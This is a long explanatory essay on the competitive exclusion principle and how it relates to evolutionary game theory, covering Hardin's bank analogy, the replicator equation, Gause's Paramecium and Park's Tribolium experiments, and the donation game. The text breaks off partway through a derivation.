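# The competitive exclusion principle in evolutionary game theory: why cooperators and defectors usually cannot coexist in well-mixed populations

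## The exclusion principle and games in well-mixed populations

The competitive exclusion principle is the ecological proposition that two populations living in the same way in the same place cannot both last, because the one that multiplies faster, even slightly, will eventually replace the other. Ecologists use it as a baseline, so when similar species coexist, they look for the difference that keeps one from driving out the rest.

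Evolutionary game theory contains a similar finding. The theory deals with populations whose members affect one another's reproduction, and it describes each encounter as a game with payoffs. Much of its literature concerns two types, cooperators and defectors, with cooperators being the better type for others to meet. When both live in a well-mixed population, where every individual is equally likely to meet any other, three of the four standard games end with one type gone. Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, treats the ecological principle and the game-theoretic finding as the same idea expressed in different terms. The two match exactly in one special case and less closely in others.

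### Complete competitors

In 1904 the American naturalist Joseph Grinnell wrote that two species with about the same food habits would not stay evenly balanced in one region for long, and that one would crowd out the other. Vito Volterra in 1926 and Alfred Lotka in 1932 derived the result from equations for competing populations. British ecologists of the 1940s called it Gause's principle, after the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause, who had tested those equations with protozoa. The present name comes from the American biologist Garrett Hardin, who summarized the principle in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960) as "Complete competitors cannot coexist."

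Complete competitors are populations that occupy exactly the same niche, and a niche is the way a population makes its living: the resources it uses and the conditions it needs. Hardin conceded that every one of his four words was ambiguous. He preferred it that way, since a tidier wording would have hidden how little anyone yet understood about the principle's limits. (He also held that only theory, and no observation, could establish it.)

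Hardin's longer version has three conditions: the two populations do not interbreed and occupy the same niche, they live in the same territory, and population A multiplies at least slightly faster than population B. If all three hold, A will completely displace B. Hardin called this the weak form because the third condition is an "if". He observed that in practice people use a stronger form, which replaces that condition with what he called the axiom of inequality: no two things or processes in the real world are precisely equal. Small differences do not matter for most purposes, but a small difference in rates of multiplication compounds. Under the stronger form, sharing a niche and a territory is therefore enough to ensure that one population will displace the other.

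Hardin illustrated the compounding with an imaginary savings bank that has two depositors. It pays one of them 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever the two accounts together reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to each depositor's holdings, and then lets the accounts grow again. The ceiling stands for the finite food and shelter of any real environment, and the interest rates stand for how efficiently two species produce offspring.

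The seizures look dramatic but do nothing to the contest. Each depositor loses the same fraction, so the ratio between the accounts is the same after a seizure as before it. Only the interest changes that ratio, and it does so by a factor of 1.0201/1.02, or about 1.000098, every year. If the accounts start out equal, the better-paid depositor is a thousand times richer after

ln 1000 / ln(1.0201/1.02) ≈ 70,000 years,

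by which time the bank has carried out some two thousand seizures. Hardin assumed that nobody can split a penny, which gives the story a definite end: after roughly 190,000 years the poorer account falls below one cent. Had the rates been 2 and 3 percent, the thousandfold lead would have taken about 700 years. The size of the gap sets the pace and has no bearing on who wins. In the scale of geological time, Hardin argued, even a difference too small for anyone to measure will finish off the slower species.

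This argument assumes that each depositor's interest rate stays the same however much the other owns, and that seizures take the same proportion of each depositor's money. If the bank instead paid a higher rate to whichever depositor was poorer, both would persist indefinitely. Biologists call a type's success frequency dependent when it changes with how common the type is, and negatively frequency dependent when it falls as the type becomes more common. *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution* states that coexistence requires negative frequency dependence. The paper also treats equal fitness in identical niches, which Hardin's axiom rules out, as a legitimate special case, described by ecology's "neutral theory".

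The principle is now stated in terms of the number of resources. Tao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interspecific information use facilitates species coexistence in ecosystems*, define it as the claim that two species living on the same resource cannot stably coexist. In their general form, a community at steady state has no more consumer species than resources. *On non-monotonic steady state response curves* (2026) contains a new proof of a sharper version, in which no stable equilibrium exists if any group of r consumers relies on fewer than r resources. Both papers include the word "stable", which Hardin left out. Coexistence is stable if the population returns to the same mixture after a small disturbance, and only stable coexistence is likely to last in real populations.

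### From payoffs to growth rates

A game between two types needs four numbers.

| | meeting a cooperator | meeting a defector |
|---|---|---|
| payoff to a cooperator | R | S |
| payoff to a defector | T | P |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment, terms from the prisoner's dilemma. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price reinterpreted the payoffs in such tables as reproductive success. The resulting theory doesn't require players to reason, because types with high payoffs spread by leaving more offspring. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that the same mathematics also describes people who copy whichever behaviour seems successful.

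The replicator equation is the usual way to turn payoffs into change over time. A type's share of the population grows in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the population's average. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) credit the equation to a 1978 paper by Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker; Peter Schuster and Sigmund named it five years later. It remains the standard model in recent work such as *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*.

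For two types the equation shrinks to a single line. Let x be the share of cooperators. Since meetings are random, any individual meets a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so the two types earn on average

π_C = Rx + S(1 − x) and π_D = Tx + P(1 − x).

The population's average payoff is xπ_C + (1 − x)π_D. Cooperators stand above it by (1 − x)(π_C − π_D), and the replicator equation therefore becomes

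dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D).

The factor x(1 − x) is positive in any mixed population, so it affects only the speed. The direction depends on which type earns more at the moment. Subtracting one payoff from the other gives

π_C − π_D = (S − P)(1 − x) − (T − R)x.

Now write g_C for S − P and g_D for T − R (Requejo-Martínez calls them a and b):

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g_C(1 − x) − g_D x].

When cooperators are very rare, almost every encounter is with a defector, so a cooperator earns S while the defectors around it earn P. The difference, g_C = S − P, is the advantage of a rare cooperator and also its per-capita growth rate. Similarly, g_D = T − R is the advantage of a rare defector, which earns T among cooperators who earn R from one another. A type can invade a population of the other type if its advantage when rare is positive.

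The equation depends on the four payoffs only through the two numbers g_C and g_D. If everyone who meets a cooperator receives ten extra units, R and T, the first column of the table, each rise by 10. Both average payoffs then rise by 10x, so the gap between them does not change. The same holds for the second column, so one can subtract R throughout the first column and P throughout the second, leaving zeros on the diagonal and g_C and g_D off it. Hauert (2003), in the online tutorial *2×2 games*, instead fixes R at 1 and P at 0, which makes g_C equal to S and g_D equal to T − 1. Because the equation does not compare R with P, it cannot show whether a population made up entirely of cooperators fares better than one made up of defectors.

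Change stops where dx/dt is zero. That happens at x = 0 and at x = 1, since an absent type has no offspring, and it happens wherever the square bracket vanishes:

x* = g_C/(g_C + g_D).

This is a real mixture only if it lies between 0 and 1, which requires g_C and g_D to have the same sign. If the signs differ, no mixture leaves the two types equally well off, and one of them spreads until it takes over the whole population, which is called fixation. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that, for any number of types, if there is no rest point at which all of them are present, every path leads to the edge of the space of possible mixtures, where at least one type has a share of zero.

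### The games by sign

The signs of g_C and g_D define four games, and each comes with a story. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police ask two suspects to incriminate each other. In Requejo-Martínez's version, both get one year in prison if they keep silent and three years if they both talk; if only one talks, he goes free and the other serves five. Counting a year in prison as −1 gives T = 0, R = −1, P = −3 and S = −5. Then g_C is −2 and g_D is 1, and the square bracket equals x − 2, which is negative for every x from 0 to 1, so cooperators decline in any mixture.

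In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch rabbits alone. A hunter who goes for rabbits gets more if the other does not, because he doesn't have to share them, but half a stag is worth more than all the rabbits. Each hunter therefore does best by doing what the other does. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift that blocks the road. Each would prefer the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than wait for the snow to melt, so each does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. In the harmony game, cooperating is better for the individual whatever the partner does, so there is no dilemma.

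The examples in the table use the same two magnitudes, 2 and 1, and differ only in sign.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (R, S, T, P) | g_C | g_D | Fate of a mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | −1, −5, 0, −3 | −2 | 1 | Defectors take over |
| Harmony game | R > T > S > P | 4, 2, 3, 0 | 2 | −1 | Cooperators take over |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 4, 0, 3, 2 | −2 | −1 | Either type takes over, depending on whether x starts above or below 2/3 |
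| Snowdrift game | T > R > S > P | 3, 2, 4, 0 | 2 | 1 | Stable coexistence at x = 2/3 |
| Neutral case | R = T, S = P | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | The shares stay as they are |

The stag hunt and the snowdrift game in the table have the same mixed rest point, two thirds cooperators. In the snowdrift game the bracket is 2 − 3x, which is positive when cooperators fall below two thirds, so they recover, and negative when they rise above it, so they decline. In the stag hunt the bracket is the negative of this, 3x − 2, so a population that strays from two thirds keeps moving away from it. Theorists call this bistability. Only the snowdrift game has stable coexistence, so solving for x* is not enough to establish it.

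Borderline cases behave much like their neighbours. If g_C is zero and g_D is positive, a rare cooperator does as well as the defectors around it, but cooperators still die out because defectors gain more from the occasional encounter with a cooperator. The share of cooperators eventually falls like 1/(g_D t), which is slower than the exponential decline in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

All of this assumes an infinitely large population. In a finite one, chance alone eventually removes one type, even in a snowdrift game. But Traulsen and Hauert note that where the replicator equation predicts coexistence, the average time until one type takes over grows exponentially with population size. This exponential delay does not occur in the neutral case, where the shares drift at random and a type with j of the N individuals takes over with probability j/N. Two exactly equal competitors in a finite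 habitat would therefore not coexist indefinitely either, so a form of exclusion holds even without the axiom of inequality in Hardin's principle. The axiom adds a reason to expect a particular winner and faster exclusion.

### How well the translation fits

Requejo-Martínez writes that, in game-theoretic terms, the exclusion principle amounts to individuals playing prisoner's dilemmas, harmony games and stag hunts in well-mixed populations. He leaves out the snowdrift game.

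The savings bank fits perfectly. A depositor's interest does not depend on the other depositor, which in the language of games means R = S and T = P. Then g_C is simply the first growth rate minus the second, g_D is the second minus the first, and g_D = −g_C. The bracket collapses to a constant, leaving

dx/dt = g_C x(1 − x).

Under this equation, the ratio of the two types grows or shrinks exponentially at the rate g_C. With g_C set to 0.000098 a year, the equation gives Hardin's 70,000 years. Traulsen and Hauert call this case constant selection. The bank has no cooperator, since neither depositor is a better partner than the other. But the equation depends only on g_C and g_D, so a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting gains the same amount whatever the partner does follows the same course as the bank.

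In other prisoner's dilemmas and in harmony games, the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors changes with the mix of strategies in the population, but the same strategy is always ahead. In the example with the prison sentences, defectors are ahead by 1 when almost everyone cooperates and by 2 when almost no one does. This is like the bank changing its interest rates but always paying the same customer the higher rate. Hardin's third condition therefore holds at every mixture, and the difference in growth compounds until the leading strategy takes over.

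In the stag hunt, the translation correctly predicts exclusion, but not for Hardin's reason, because neither type is always the faster one. Cooperators multiply faster when their share of the population is above a threshold, and defectors multiply faster when it is below, so whether "A multiplies faster than B" is true depends on the starting mixture. Ecologists call outcomes that depend on history "priority effects", in which the order of arrival helps to decide which species stays. Zou and Rudolf, in *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects*, trace one of their two classes of priority effects to positive frequency dependence, where a type does better the more common it is, as in the stag hunt. Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019), in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects*, analyse such cases with the theory that ecologists use to tell coexistence from exclusion.

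When Hardin wrote about the exclusion principle, the ecologist Thomas Park had been putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade. One species always died out, and Hardin counted every trial as a case of the principle. Under some fixed conditions, however, the surviving species varied from trial to trial, and Hardin admitted that the interpretation was by no means clear. The variation could come from a threshold like that of the stag hunt, if the populations started close to it, or from chance among small numbers of beetles.

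The snowdrift game violates Hardin's axiom of inequality, which states that no two growth rates are ever precisely equal. When two thirds of the population cooperate, both types in the table's example earn exactly 8/3. The axiom is reasonable for unrelated rates, but in a snowdrift game whichever type is ahead becomes more common and loses its lead as a result. Selection therefore drives the two rates towards equality and restores it after a disturbance. This does not refute the weak form of the principle, because its third condition, that one population multiplies faster throughout, is not met. The strong form needs the additional argument that types with this sort of feedback between them cannot be complete competitors. The ecologist A. J. Nicholson made a similar point in a 1933 aphorism that Hardin quotes with approval. He wrote that for several species to persist together, each must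 have some advantage over all the others with respect to one or more of the factors that control its numbers. The condition that both g_C and g_D be positive is similar, since it means that each type has the advantage when it is rare.

Hardin's other two conditions also change somewhat when applied to these models. "The same territory" becomes "a well-mixed population", which is a stricter condition. Two types can share an island and still meet mostly their own kind, and then the equation above does not apply. "Not interbreeding" becomes the assumption that offspring always belong to their parent's type, which rules out mutation. Cooperators and defectors usually belong to one species, whereas Hardin wrote mainly about separate species, but he considered competing variants of one gene within a population to be perfectly isomorphic with species competing for one niche.

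His first condition, the shared niche, has no counterpart in the game. A payoff table records how well each type does against each other type, but not what they eat. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, worked out which ecological relationships each game can represent. A stag hunt always corresponds to competition. A prisoner's dilemma can correspond to competition, but also to predation or parasitism, and a predator that eats its prey to extinction is not the prey's complete competitor. The snowdrift game is compatible with competition, predation and mutual benefit. Mathematics is therefore enough to conclude that one type will vanish if the two play one of the three games, but inferring that they play one of those games from the fact that they share a niche requires knowledge of their biology that the payoffs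 do not contain.

Tarnita and Traulsen raise a second difficulty, which applies even to the prisoner's dilemma. Ecologists usually describe interacting populations with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which track absolute numbers. These equations include each type's intrinsic growth rate, meaning its growth rate when alone and uncrowded, and the effect of each type on each other type. In a population of limited size, they agree with the replicator equation only if the intrinsic growth rates are equal. The replicator equation still describes Hardin's bank, whose accounts differ only in growth rate, because the bank's seizures take the same proportion of each account. The difference in growth rates therefore stays constant and can be included in the payoffs. This no longer works when crowding affects the two types unequally.

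In their example, cooperators reduce one another's growth rate by 3 per unit of density and raise that of defectors by 1. Defectors reduce the growth rate of cooperators by 5 and that of one another by 4. As payoffs, these numbers are T = 1, R = −3, P = −4 and S = −5, which make a prisoner's dilemma. Defectors with an intrinsic growth rate of 1 settle at a density of 1/4 when alone, because crowding then cancels growth. A few cooperators entering that population have their growth rate reduced by 5 × 1/4, so they increase if their intrinsic rate exceeds 5/4. If it is 1, the same as the defectors', they die out, as the replicator equation predicts. If it is 2, they can invade, and because defectors can also invade a population of cooperators, the two types coexist. The densities settle at 3/17 for cooperators and 5/17 for defectors, so three eighths of the population cooperate indefinitely,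 even though it is well mixed and the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Tarnita and Traulsen prefer not to call the two types cooperators and defectors here, because the names wrongly imply that cooperators will die out.

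## Gause's Paramecium experiments and what they can prove

Georgy Gause, a zoologist at the University of Moscow, tested the equations of Lotka and Volterra on living populations only a few years after they were published. Darwin had written that probably nobody could say, in any single case, why one species had beaten another. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause tried to answer that question for a few species in a test tube, and to find out whether the losing species would die out or survive in smaller numbers.

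### One niche in a test tube

Gause's first protozoa experiments gave contradictory results. He raised *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria, with another protozoan, *Stylonychia mytilus*, in diluted oatmeal water. He estimated that one *Stylonychia* took up the room of 5.5 *Paramecium*. In a thicker oatmeal broth with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* held back *Stylonychia* and was hardly harmed by it. Gause called this the "alchemical stage" of the research because the results looked arbitrary without control over the medium.

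Gause wanted a habitat with a single niche, which is rare in nature. On an island in the Black Sea, for example, four species of tern nested in one colony. One hunted fish on the open sea, another caught locusts and lizards on the steppe, and the other two fished near the shore at different distances from it. If each species wins in its own niche, an observer counting birds across the whole island will still find all four, however strong the exclusion within each niche.

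In the main experiments, Gause fed his protozoa one species of bacterium, *Bacillus pyocyaneus*. He grew the bacteria separately and moved a fixed amount into a salt solution in which they did not multiply, so he controlled the food supply. Each tube held 5 cubic centimetres and started with 20 individuals of one species, or 20 of each of two species. Every day he spun the tube in a centrifuge, drew off the old liquid above the animals and poured in fresh medium. Every other day he also rinsed the animals to remove their waste. To track the populations, he removed a tenth of the contents daily, counted the animals in it and threw the sample away.

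The first series ran for 25 days in 21 tubes. It included *P. caudatum*, *P. aurelia*, and *Stylonychia pustulata*, with each species alone in three to five tubes and each pair in three. Because one *P. aurelia* has about 0.39 times the volume of one *P. caudatum*, Gause compared the two species by total volume, using one *P. caudatum* as the unit. When grown together, both increased for about eight days, until they were using all the food. Then *P. caudatum* declined and *P. aurelia* replaced it. *Stylonychia* lost to both *Paramecium* species. Three tubes per pair is a small sample, but the same species lost in all three.

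The salt solution was too acidic for *Paramecium*, which left some doubt about what had limited its growth. Gause repeated the work in a buffered solution, which holds its acidity steady, and used fewer bacteria so that food would run out long before waste built up. Each species grown alone reached the following volumes.

| | Half food | Full food |
|---|---|---|
| *P. caudatum* alone | 64 | 137 |
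| *P. aurelia* alone | 105 | 195 |

Doubling the food roughly doubled both populations, which is good evidence that food limited their size. *P. aurelia* again displaced *P. caudatum* at both food levels.

Gause attributed the victory of *P. aurelia* to its resistance to the waste products of the bacterium he fed it, but with other food the balance shifted. In *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster under their conditions and that *P. aurelia* coped better with waste. They concluded that *P. caudatum* would win where quick use of the food decides the contest, and *P. aurelia* where resistance to waste does. The exclusion principle predicts that one of two such species will disappear, but not which one, and a change in the medium can reverse the outcome.

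Gause then kept *P. aurelia* with *P. bursaria* on a mixed diet of bacteria, which float in the upper layer of the liquid, and yeast, which sinks (*The Principles of Biocoenology*, 1936). Either species can live anywhere in the tube, but *P. aurelia* makes better use of the bacteria and *P. bursaria* of the yeast. The two settled into a stable mixture and returned to it after most disturbances. After some disturbances, however, they settled at a different mixture, because *P. aurelia* is sensitive to waste. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, shows that *P. caudatum*, which lost the earlier contest, also coexisted with *P. bursaria*, so it was not simply too weak to survive alongside any other species.

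### The competition equations

Gause pictured a habitat as a number of places. A species growing alone fills them up to its capacity K, and its growth slows in proportion to the places already taken. A competitor takes places too, though one of its members may count for more or less than one. With N1 and N2 for the sizes of the two populations and r1 and r2 for their growth rates in an empty habitat, the Lotka–Volterra competition equations are

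dN1/dt = r1 N1 (K1 − N1 − α12 N2)/K1

dN2/dt = r2 N2 (K2 − N2 − α21 N1)/K2.

The coefficient α12 is the number of species 1's places that one individual of species 2 occupies, and α21 is the number of species 2's places that one individual of species 1 occupies. If the two species use entirely different niches, both coefficients are zero.

These coefficients can reflect a measurable mechanism. Gause also grew two yeasts whose populations stop growing when the alcohol they excrete kills their young buds. With some access to air, one yeast produced 1.25 times as much alcohol per unit of volume as the other. From the growth curves of the mixed culture alone, Gause had calculated that each unit of this yeast took the place of 1.25 units of the other. Without air, the alcohol measurements gave a coefficient of about 2.1 and the growth curves gave about 3.1, so he suspected that other waste products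 played a part.

When a few individuals of species 1 enter a habitat that species 2 has already filled, N1 is close to zero and N2 equals K2, so species 1 can increase only if K1 is greater than α12 K2. Likewise, species 2 can increase in a habitat filled by species 1 only if K2 is greater than α21 K1. Each condition can hold or fail, so competition has four possible outcomes.

| Can species 1 invade? | Can species 2 invade? | Outcome | Game with the same signs |
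|---|---|---|---|
| Yes: α12 < K1/K2 | No: α21 > K2/K1 | Species 1 excludes species 2 | Harmony game |
| No: α12 > K1/K2 | Yes: α21 < K2/K1 | Species 2 excludes species 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| No: α12 > K1/K2 | No: α21 > K2/K1 | Either excludes the other, depending on the starting numbers | Stag hunt |
| Yes: α12 < K1/K2 | Yes: α21 < K2/K1 | Stable coexistence | Snowdrift game |

The growth rates r1 and r2 are not in the table. The outcome in a full habitat depends on how well a species grows when crowded, not on how fast it grows in an empty one.

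The last column follows from a short calculation. Suppose that both species have the same growth rate r and the same capacity K, and let x be species 1's share of the total population N. The per-capita growth rate of species 1 minus that of species 2 is

(r/K)[(N2 + α21 N1) − (N1 + α12 N2)] = (rN/K)[(1 − α12)(1 − x) − (1 − α21)x],

and since a share changes at x(1 − x) times this gap,

dx/dt = (rN/K) x(1 − x)[(1 − α12)(1 − x) − (1 − α21)x].

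This is the replicator equation for two types, with g_C proportional to 1 − α12 and g_D proportional to 1 − α21, if species 1 stands in the cooperators' place. The factor rN/K changes as the populations grow, but it is always positive, so it affects the speed and leaves the direction alone. (If the capacities differ and the growth rates do not, g_C is proportional to 1/K2 − α12/K1, whose sign answers the first question in the table.)

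Coexistence therefore requires both coefficients to be below one, which means each species must hinder itself more than it hinders its rival. If α12 = 0.2 and α21 = 0.6, the mixture settles at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds of species 1, the same share as in the snowdrift example above. With α12 = 1.8 and α21 = 1.4, the rest point is again at two thirds, but it is the unstable threshold of a stag hunt. The coefficients measure only how strongly the species compete, so neither species has to be a cooperator in any ordinary sense.

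Unlike the payoff table, the equations can represent a shared niche. Volterra assumed that both species live on one food, that each individual of species 1 lowers the supply by h1 and each of species 2 by h2, and that growth slows in proportion to the shortage. An individual of species 2 then takes up α12 = h2/h1 places of species 1, and an individual of species 1 takes up α21 = h1/h2 places of species 2, so the product of the two coefficients is one. If α12 is smaller than K1/K2, α21 must therefore be larger than K2/K1, and if α12 is larger, α21 must be smaller. This rules out both the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, so except in a perfect tie, one species excludes the other, whatever the starting numbers.

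In Volterra's case, the species that can keep growing under the greater shortage wins. Ecologists now call a generalized form of this David Tilman's R* rule. Simha (2022) states the rule as follows: the species that can persist at the lowest level of a shared resource will outcompete the rest.

Gause's numbers come very close to the tie. At half food, *P. aurelia* levels off at 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64, so Gause inferred that one unit of *P. caudatum* eats as much as 105/64, or 1.64, units of *P. aurelia*. With *P. aurelia* as species 1, that makes α12 equal to K1/K2 and α21 equal to K2/K1. On the fifth day the mixed tubes held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. The sum 65/105 + 25/64 is just over 1, so the two species were using all the food. Under the equations, both populations should then have stayed at those sizes.

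Gause's daily sampling kept the competition going. Each day he removed a tenth of the animals, which freed some food, and the species that grew back faster took more than its share. When food is plentiful, *P. aurelia* grows at a rate of 1.12 a day and *P. caudatum* at 0.79. To replace the daily loss, *P. aurelia* needs on average about 9 percent of the food to be free, and *P. caudatum* about 13 percent. Once *P. aurelia* has reduced the free food to 9 percent, *P. caudatum* shrinks by about 3 percent a day. At that rate it would need about a hundred days to fall from 25 units to one. The removals affected the ratio between the species because growth stopped when the food ran out and each removal restarted it. The seizures in Hardin's bank had no such effect on the depositors, since their interest accrued all the time. Gause used the equations only to identify the winner and left the pace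 of displacement to later research. His data can still be used to study that pace, and *gauseR* (Clark and Mühlbauer, 2025) provides software for fitting the equations to them.

### A principle with several fathers

British ecologists named the principle after Gause largely because of David Lack, who studied the finches of the Galápagos Islands. Lack at first accepted that the differences between the birds' beaks had no important connection to diet, but he changed his mind after considering Gause's argument. He reasoned that if several species of ground finch lived together on one island, something must be keeping them from competing effectively, and he looked for it in their diets. In March 1944 the British Ecological Society held a symposium on closely related species, where Lack and the ecologists Charles Elton and George Varley defended "Gause's contention". Captain Diver attacked it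 as dangerously oversimplified and asked what "similar ecology" meant.

Hardin considered the name a mistake. He noted that the idea had originated 10, 12, 18, 40 or about 100 years before the symposium, depending on whether one credited Gause, Lotka (1932), Volterra (1926), Grinnell (1904) or Darwin. Gause also cites a 1924 paper by J. B. S. Haldane as earlier than Volterra's. In 1959 the ecologist Miklos Udvardy had proposed "Grinnell's axiom". Hardin thought this partly fair, but he expected someone to find a predecessor of Grinnell's, and he had himself found a passage in an economics review of 1883 about two merchants who undercut each other. He chose a name that describes the idea, so that the discovery of an earlier source could not make it obsolete.

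Hardin also quoted with approval an unfair complaint by Gilbert, Reynoldson and Hobart (1952) that Gause had drawn no general conclusions and had written nothing resembling the principle. Gause wrote that the competition equations allow no equilibrium between species in the same niche, and that two species both survive indefinitely only if each occupies a different niche in which it has an advantage over the other. He correctly credited the mathematical result to others. He connected it with the ecologists' idea of a niche and showed animals behaving as it predicted.

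### Flour beetles and the unpredictable winner

Gause could predict the likely winner from how each species grew alone, but Thomas Park could not do the same for his flour beetles, which produced different winners under the same conditions. Park's two species, *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*, are close relatives that live in and eat milled grain. *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*, a review, reports that how well each species did alone in a given environment did not predict which one would survive. It also reports that populations descended from winners did not win more often, so the winners had apparently not passed on a superior ability to compete.

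The beetles' eating habits make a threshold like the stag hunt's plausible. Besides sharing the same flour, the two species eat eggs and pupae, both their own and each other's, as *Consequences of phenological shifts are determined by the number of generations* notes. If each species destroys more of the other's brood than of its own, both coefficients can rise above the thresholds in the table, and the more numerous species wins. The order of arrival then matters too, and can decide the outcome, according to *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment*. Near the threshold, a few early deaths can cause different species to win in two cultures with the same starting numbers.

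In 1968, Park, P. H. Leslie and David Mertz reported cultures in which both beetles persisted, a result they found hard to interpret. In *Park's Tribolium Competition Experiments*, Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues offer an explanation based on a model that follows the insects through their life stages. For certain strengths of competition, the model has three stable outcomes under identical conditions. Either species can survive alone, or both can survive in numbers that alternate between two levels. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, two species cannot coexist stably if either one can exclude the other.

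### What counts as a test

In *The Competitive Structure of Communities*, Vandermeer (1969) describes growing Gause's two species, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum*, together in Michigan for 32 days, also in 5 millilitres of liquid from which he took a tenth each day. The carrying capacities were 671 for *P. aurelia* and 366 for *P. caudatum*, so coexistence required α12 to be below 1.83 and α21 below 0.55. The values that fitted his curves best were 1.75 and 0.30. Under the equations, the two species would therefore coexist, with about five *P. caudatum* to each *P. aurelia*. This is weak evidence for permanent coexistence, because α12 was only slightly below its limit and he found the coefficients by trial and error, but the result still differs greatly from Gause's in Moscow, where one species decisively outcompeted the other.

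A believer in the exclusion principle can reply that the strains came from different ponds and the broth was different, so there must have been some difference in niche that was absent from Gause's tubes. Gilbert, Reynoldson and Hobart had this kind of reply in mind when they warned of "a danger of a circular process". The observer takes the principle as confirmed if one species dies out, but if both survive, concludes that their niches differ and looks for the difference, so no outcome can count against the principle.

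Hardin accepted the description but denied that it was an objection. He thought only theory could establish the principle, so he considered Gause wrong to believe he had been testing it. He argued that Newton's first law is in the same position. It states that a body stays at rest or moves in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Because gravity reaches everywhere, an observer in space would see no body moving in a straight line and would attribute every curved path to a force, so no observation could refute the law by itself. Hardin added that scientists test a whole system of laws, and when a prediction fails, there is no rule for which part to change.

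Hardin was right about the logic. It is a theorem in Volterra's model that two species limited by one food cannot coexist stably, and no experiment can overturn a theorem. An experiment can show that a model does not describe a particular population, and Gause's book contains a clear example. Lotka and Volterra's separate equations for a predator and its prey predict that the two populations will rise and fall in turn forever. When Gause put *Didinium*, a predatory protozoan, in with *P. caudatum*, it ate all of them and then starved. Gause then did what Hardin thought scientists should do when a prediction fails. He looked for what the equations had left out, rather than declaring the mathematics false, and found that hungry *Didinium* keep dividing into ever smaller individuals that can still attack.

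The comparison with Newton also shows that ecology lacked an independent way to check its explanations. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force on a planet from masses and distances, so physicists can calculate the force that bends the planet's path without observing the path. Ecologists have no such check on a niche difference they infer only from the fact that two species coexist. The critics were right about this, because coexistence cannot be the only evidence for the difference meant to explain it.

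The American ecologist LaMont Cole, who considered the principle little more than an empty maxim, raised a related objection. If Hardin's axiom of inequality applies to rates of multiplication, it presumably applies to niches too, in which case complete competitors don't exist and the principle applies to nothing. Gause himself thought it unlikely that two species ever use their surroundings in exactly the same way. But the equations can predict exclusion without identical niches. Suppose two species have equal growth rates and capacities, and each individual of the first takes up 0.9 of a place for the second, while each individual of the second takes up 1.1 places for the first. The first species will disappear, even if their diets overlap only in part. The principle therefore has content as a statement about how much two species must differ to coexist, with complete competitors as the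 extreme case.

Savile's *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960) raised a more practical objection from field botany. It pointed to the Arctic, where the physical environment often overrides competition and related plants with extremely similar needs frequently grow together, more or less at random. Harsh conditions alone do not prevent exclusion, because a frost that kills the same fraction of each species leaves their ratio unchanged, just as the seizures in Hardin's bank did. But if chance decides which seed lands on bare ground, the climate may change before a slight advantage shows, and the principle can then be true while explaining almost nothing about which plants grow where.

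Hardin's best defence of the principle was that it is useful as an instruction. He wrote that to assert it is to point out that "every instance of apparent coexistence must be accounted ...", a line that Simha still quotes. Because of the principle, Lack examined the diets of his finches, which he had thought unimportant. The principle can also be tested when the ecologist measures the difference between species before knowing the outcome of their competition.

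That doesn't require a perfect definition of the niche. Justus (2019), a philosopher of science, argues that the principle is perhaps the best candidate for a distinctively ecological law and that, contrary to a widespread view, the niche concept is not central to it. The competition equations partly support him because they contain growth rates, carrying capacities and competition coefficients, but no term for the niche. Gause estimated one of those coefficients from alcohol measurements, without using data from the mixed culture it was meant to explain.

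Vandermeer predicted how four protozoa, *P. aurelia*, *P. caudatum*, *P. bursaria* and *Blepharisma*, would fare in a shared tube. He used only growth rates and carrying capacities measured in single-species cultures, and competition coefficients measured in all six pairings. He calculated that *P. bursaria* would die out, *Blepharisma* would become very rare, and the other two would remain common. When he then grew the four together, the populations ended up as predicted, except that *Blepharisma* stayed more numerous than he had calculated. The prediction could have failed, and it did not rely on searching for hidden differences between the species afterward.

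## The prisoner's dilemma and the harmony game: one type always wins

Vandermeer could predict which protozoa would survive together because he had measured how each species affected the others. In a game, the four payoffs specify how each type affects the other, and for the simplest prisoner's dilemma we can calculate by hand how defectors replace cooperators over time.

### The donation game

In the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. A defector incurs no cost and gives nothing. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) uses these payoffs as its basic prisoner's dilemma. If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators each receive 3 and lose 1, so R = 2. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3, so S = −1 and T = 3. Two defectors each get P = 0.

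The advantages when rare are g_C = −1 and g_D = 1. The square bracket in the replicator equation is then −(1 − x) − x, which equals −1 at every mixture, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = −x(1 − x).

This is the equation of Hardin's bank, with a far bigger gap between the two interest rates. If x₀ is the share of cooperators at the start, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks exponentially:

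x/(1 − x) = [x₀/(1 − x₀)] e^(−t).

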